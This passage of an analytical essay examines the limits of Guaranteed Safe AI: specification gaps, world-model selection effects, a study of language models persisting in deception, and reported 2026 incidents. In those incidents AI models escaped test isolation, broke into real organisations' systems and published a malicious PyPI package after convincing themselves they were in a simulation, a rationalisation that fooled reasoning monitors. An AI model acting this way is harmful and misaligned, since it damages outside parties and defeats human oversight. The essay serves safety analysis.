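The list makes the proof feasible, and it could stop an AI system from ordering a sequence the board has not approved. However, the proof now covers only the machine. The board has to judge from biological evidence whether the approved sequences are harmless. Hatfield-Dodds is right that this moves the problem. The Dutch engineers did the same with their bridges, but their list was easier to write because they understood the machinery.

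Finding out what people want is also partly a matter of labour. At the Maeslantkering storm surge barrier, an AI system that worked through unusual cases with the experts might have found out what the documents left unexplained. It would have had less success with the traffic lights at the Princess Marijke locks. The experts there had no settled view of how the lights should work, so someone had to decide, and a faster theorem prover wouldn't have helped with that.

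Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but doubts that such software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it doesn't, companies will keep using unverified systems, and GS AI will not address the risks from those systems.

### Policies that find the gaps

The synthesis algorithm searched for any winning strategy and found one in which the robot trapped another robot. The robot didn't need to understand its situation to win this way. Critics of GS AI expect more capable policies to find more of these gaps in the specification.

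One reason is a selection effect. Suppose an AI system generates a million plans for running a factory, and the world model wrongly rates one in 10,000 of them as both safe and extremely productive. A random choice would almost certainly avoid these hundred plans, but a system that picks the plan with the highest predicted output will choose one of them, because the model predicts more output from them than from any realistic plan. The verifier uses the same world model, so it will approve the plan. A sound model would prevent this, but only because it would not contain these errors.

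Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, object that Dalrymple and colleagues' definition is static, because it covers a fixed policy in a fixed model and leaves out what the agent learns afterwards. In one experiment, language models chose repeatedly between an honest action worth 10 points and a deceptive one worth 100 points if it succeeded and −100 if it failed. Deception has the higher expected score only if the chance of detection is below 45%. Agents prompted to treat this chance as at most 10% kept deceiving even when detection was almost certain. If an agent's model cannot represent any chance above 10%, its estimate cannot rise above 10%, however often the agent is caught.

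The experiment is weak evidence against GS AI. It concerns the agents' own beliefs, which the researchers induced with a prompt, whereas the verifier in GS AI uses a separate model that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring and repeated verification, so their proposal is less static than the definition alone suggests. But the mathematical point applies to any world model learned from data. If the truth lies outside the hypotheses the model can represent, more data will not correct the model.

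Requiring well-separated specifications would prevent a policy from satisfying its specification by making an assumption false. GS AI already avoids part of this problem. Its world models return possible outcomes for every state and action, so as long as the set of outcomes is never empty, the policy can't reach a point where it no longer has to meet its requirements. The problem returns if the engineer adds a long-run assumption, such as that an operator will eventually respond to each alarm. A policy might then satisfy its specification by keeping the operator too busy to respond. A check for well-separation would reveal this if the model describes how the policy's actions affect the operator.

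If the model leaves out that influence, the check does not detect it. For instance, the assumption that a test computer has no internet connection counts as well-separated in a model where no action can create one. But an AI system can still create a connection by exploiting an unknown software vulnerability it finds. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment this way.

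### When the tests were online

In a second group of incidents, the assumption of isolation was false from the start. Anthropic describes four of them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its Claude models were taking tests in which they had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and in all four cases they broke into the systems of real organizations. The earliest incident was in January 2026, but nobody noticed the open connection until July.

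In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model had earlier reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be unacceptable, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

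Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. By September, the company had found that the models' reasoning was also biased. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when they saw the same evidence without the preceding context. When Anthropic edited the record to make a simulation less plausible, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

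The tests involved no formal world model or proof, so the incidents did not test GS AI. But "this computer cannot reach the internet" is about as simple as an assumption can be, and it was about machines that engineers had set up themselves. A proof that the models could not harm outsiders would have used it as a premise and would have stayed valid during the attacks. Moon and Varshney's guarantee depends on a similar premise.

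The incidents also give some reason to doubt that stronger policies are always worse at respecting such limits. In a simulated repeat of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Training evidently matters as well as capability, although Anthropic warns that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to real systems.

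Unlike a liveness assumption, the assumption that a computer is offline is easy to monitor, because a single message to a public address disproves it. However, a monitor's reliability depends on what it observes. Anthropic found that its new monitors for blocking dangerous actions reliably catch this behaviour. Other monitors, which read the models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack because they also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.
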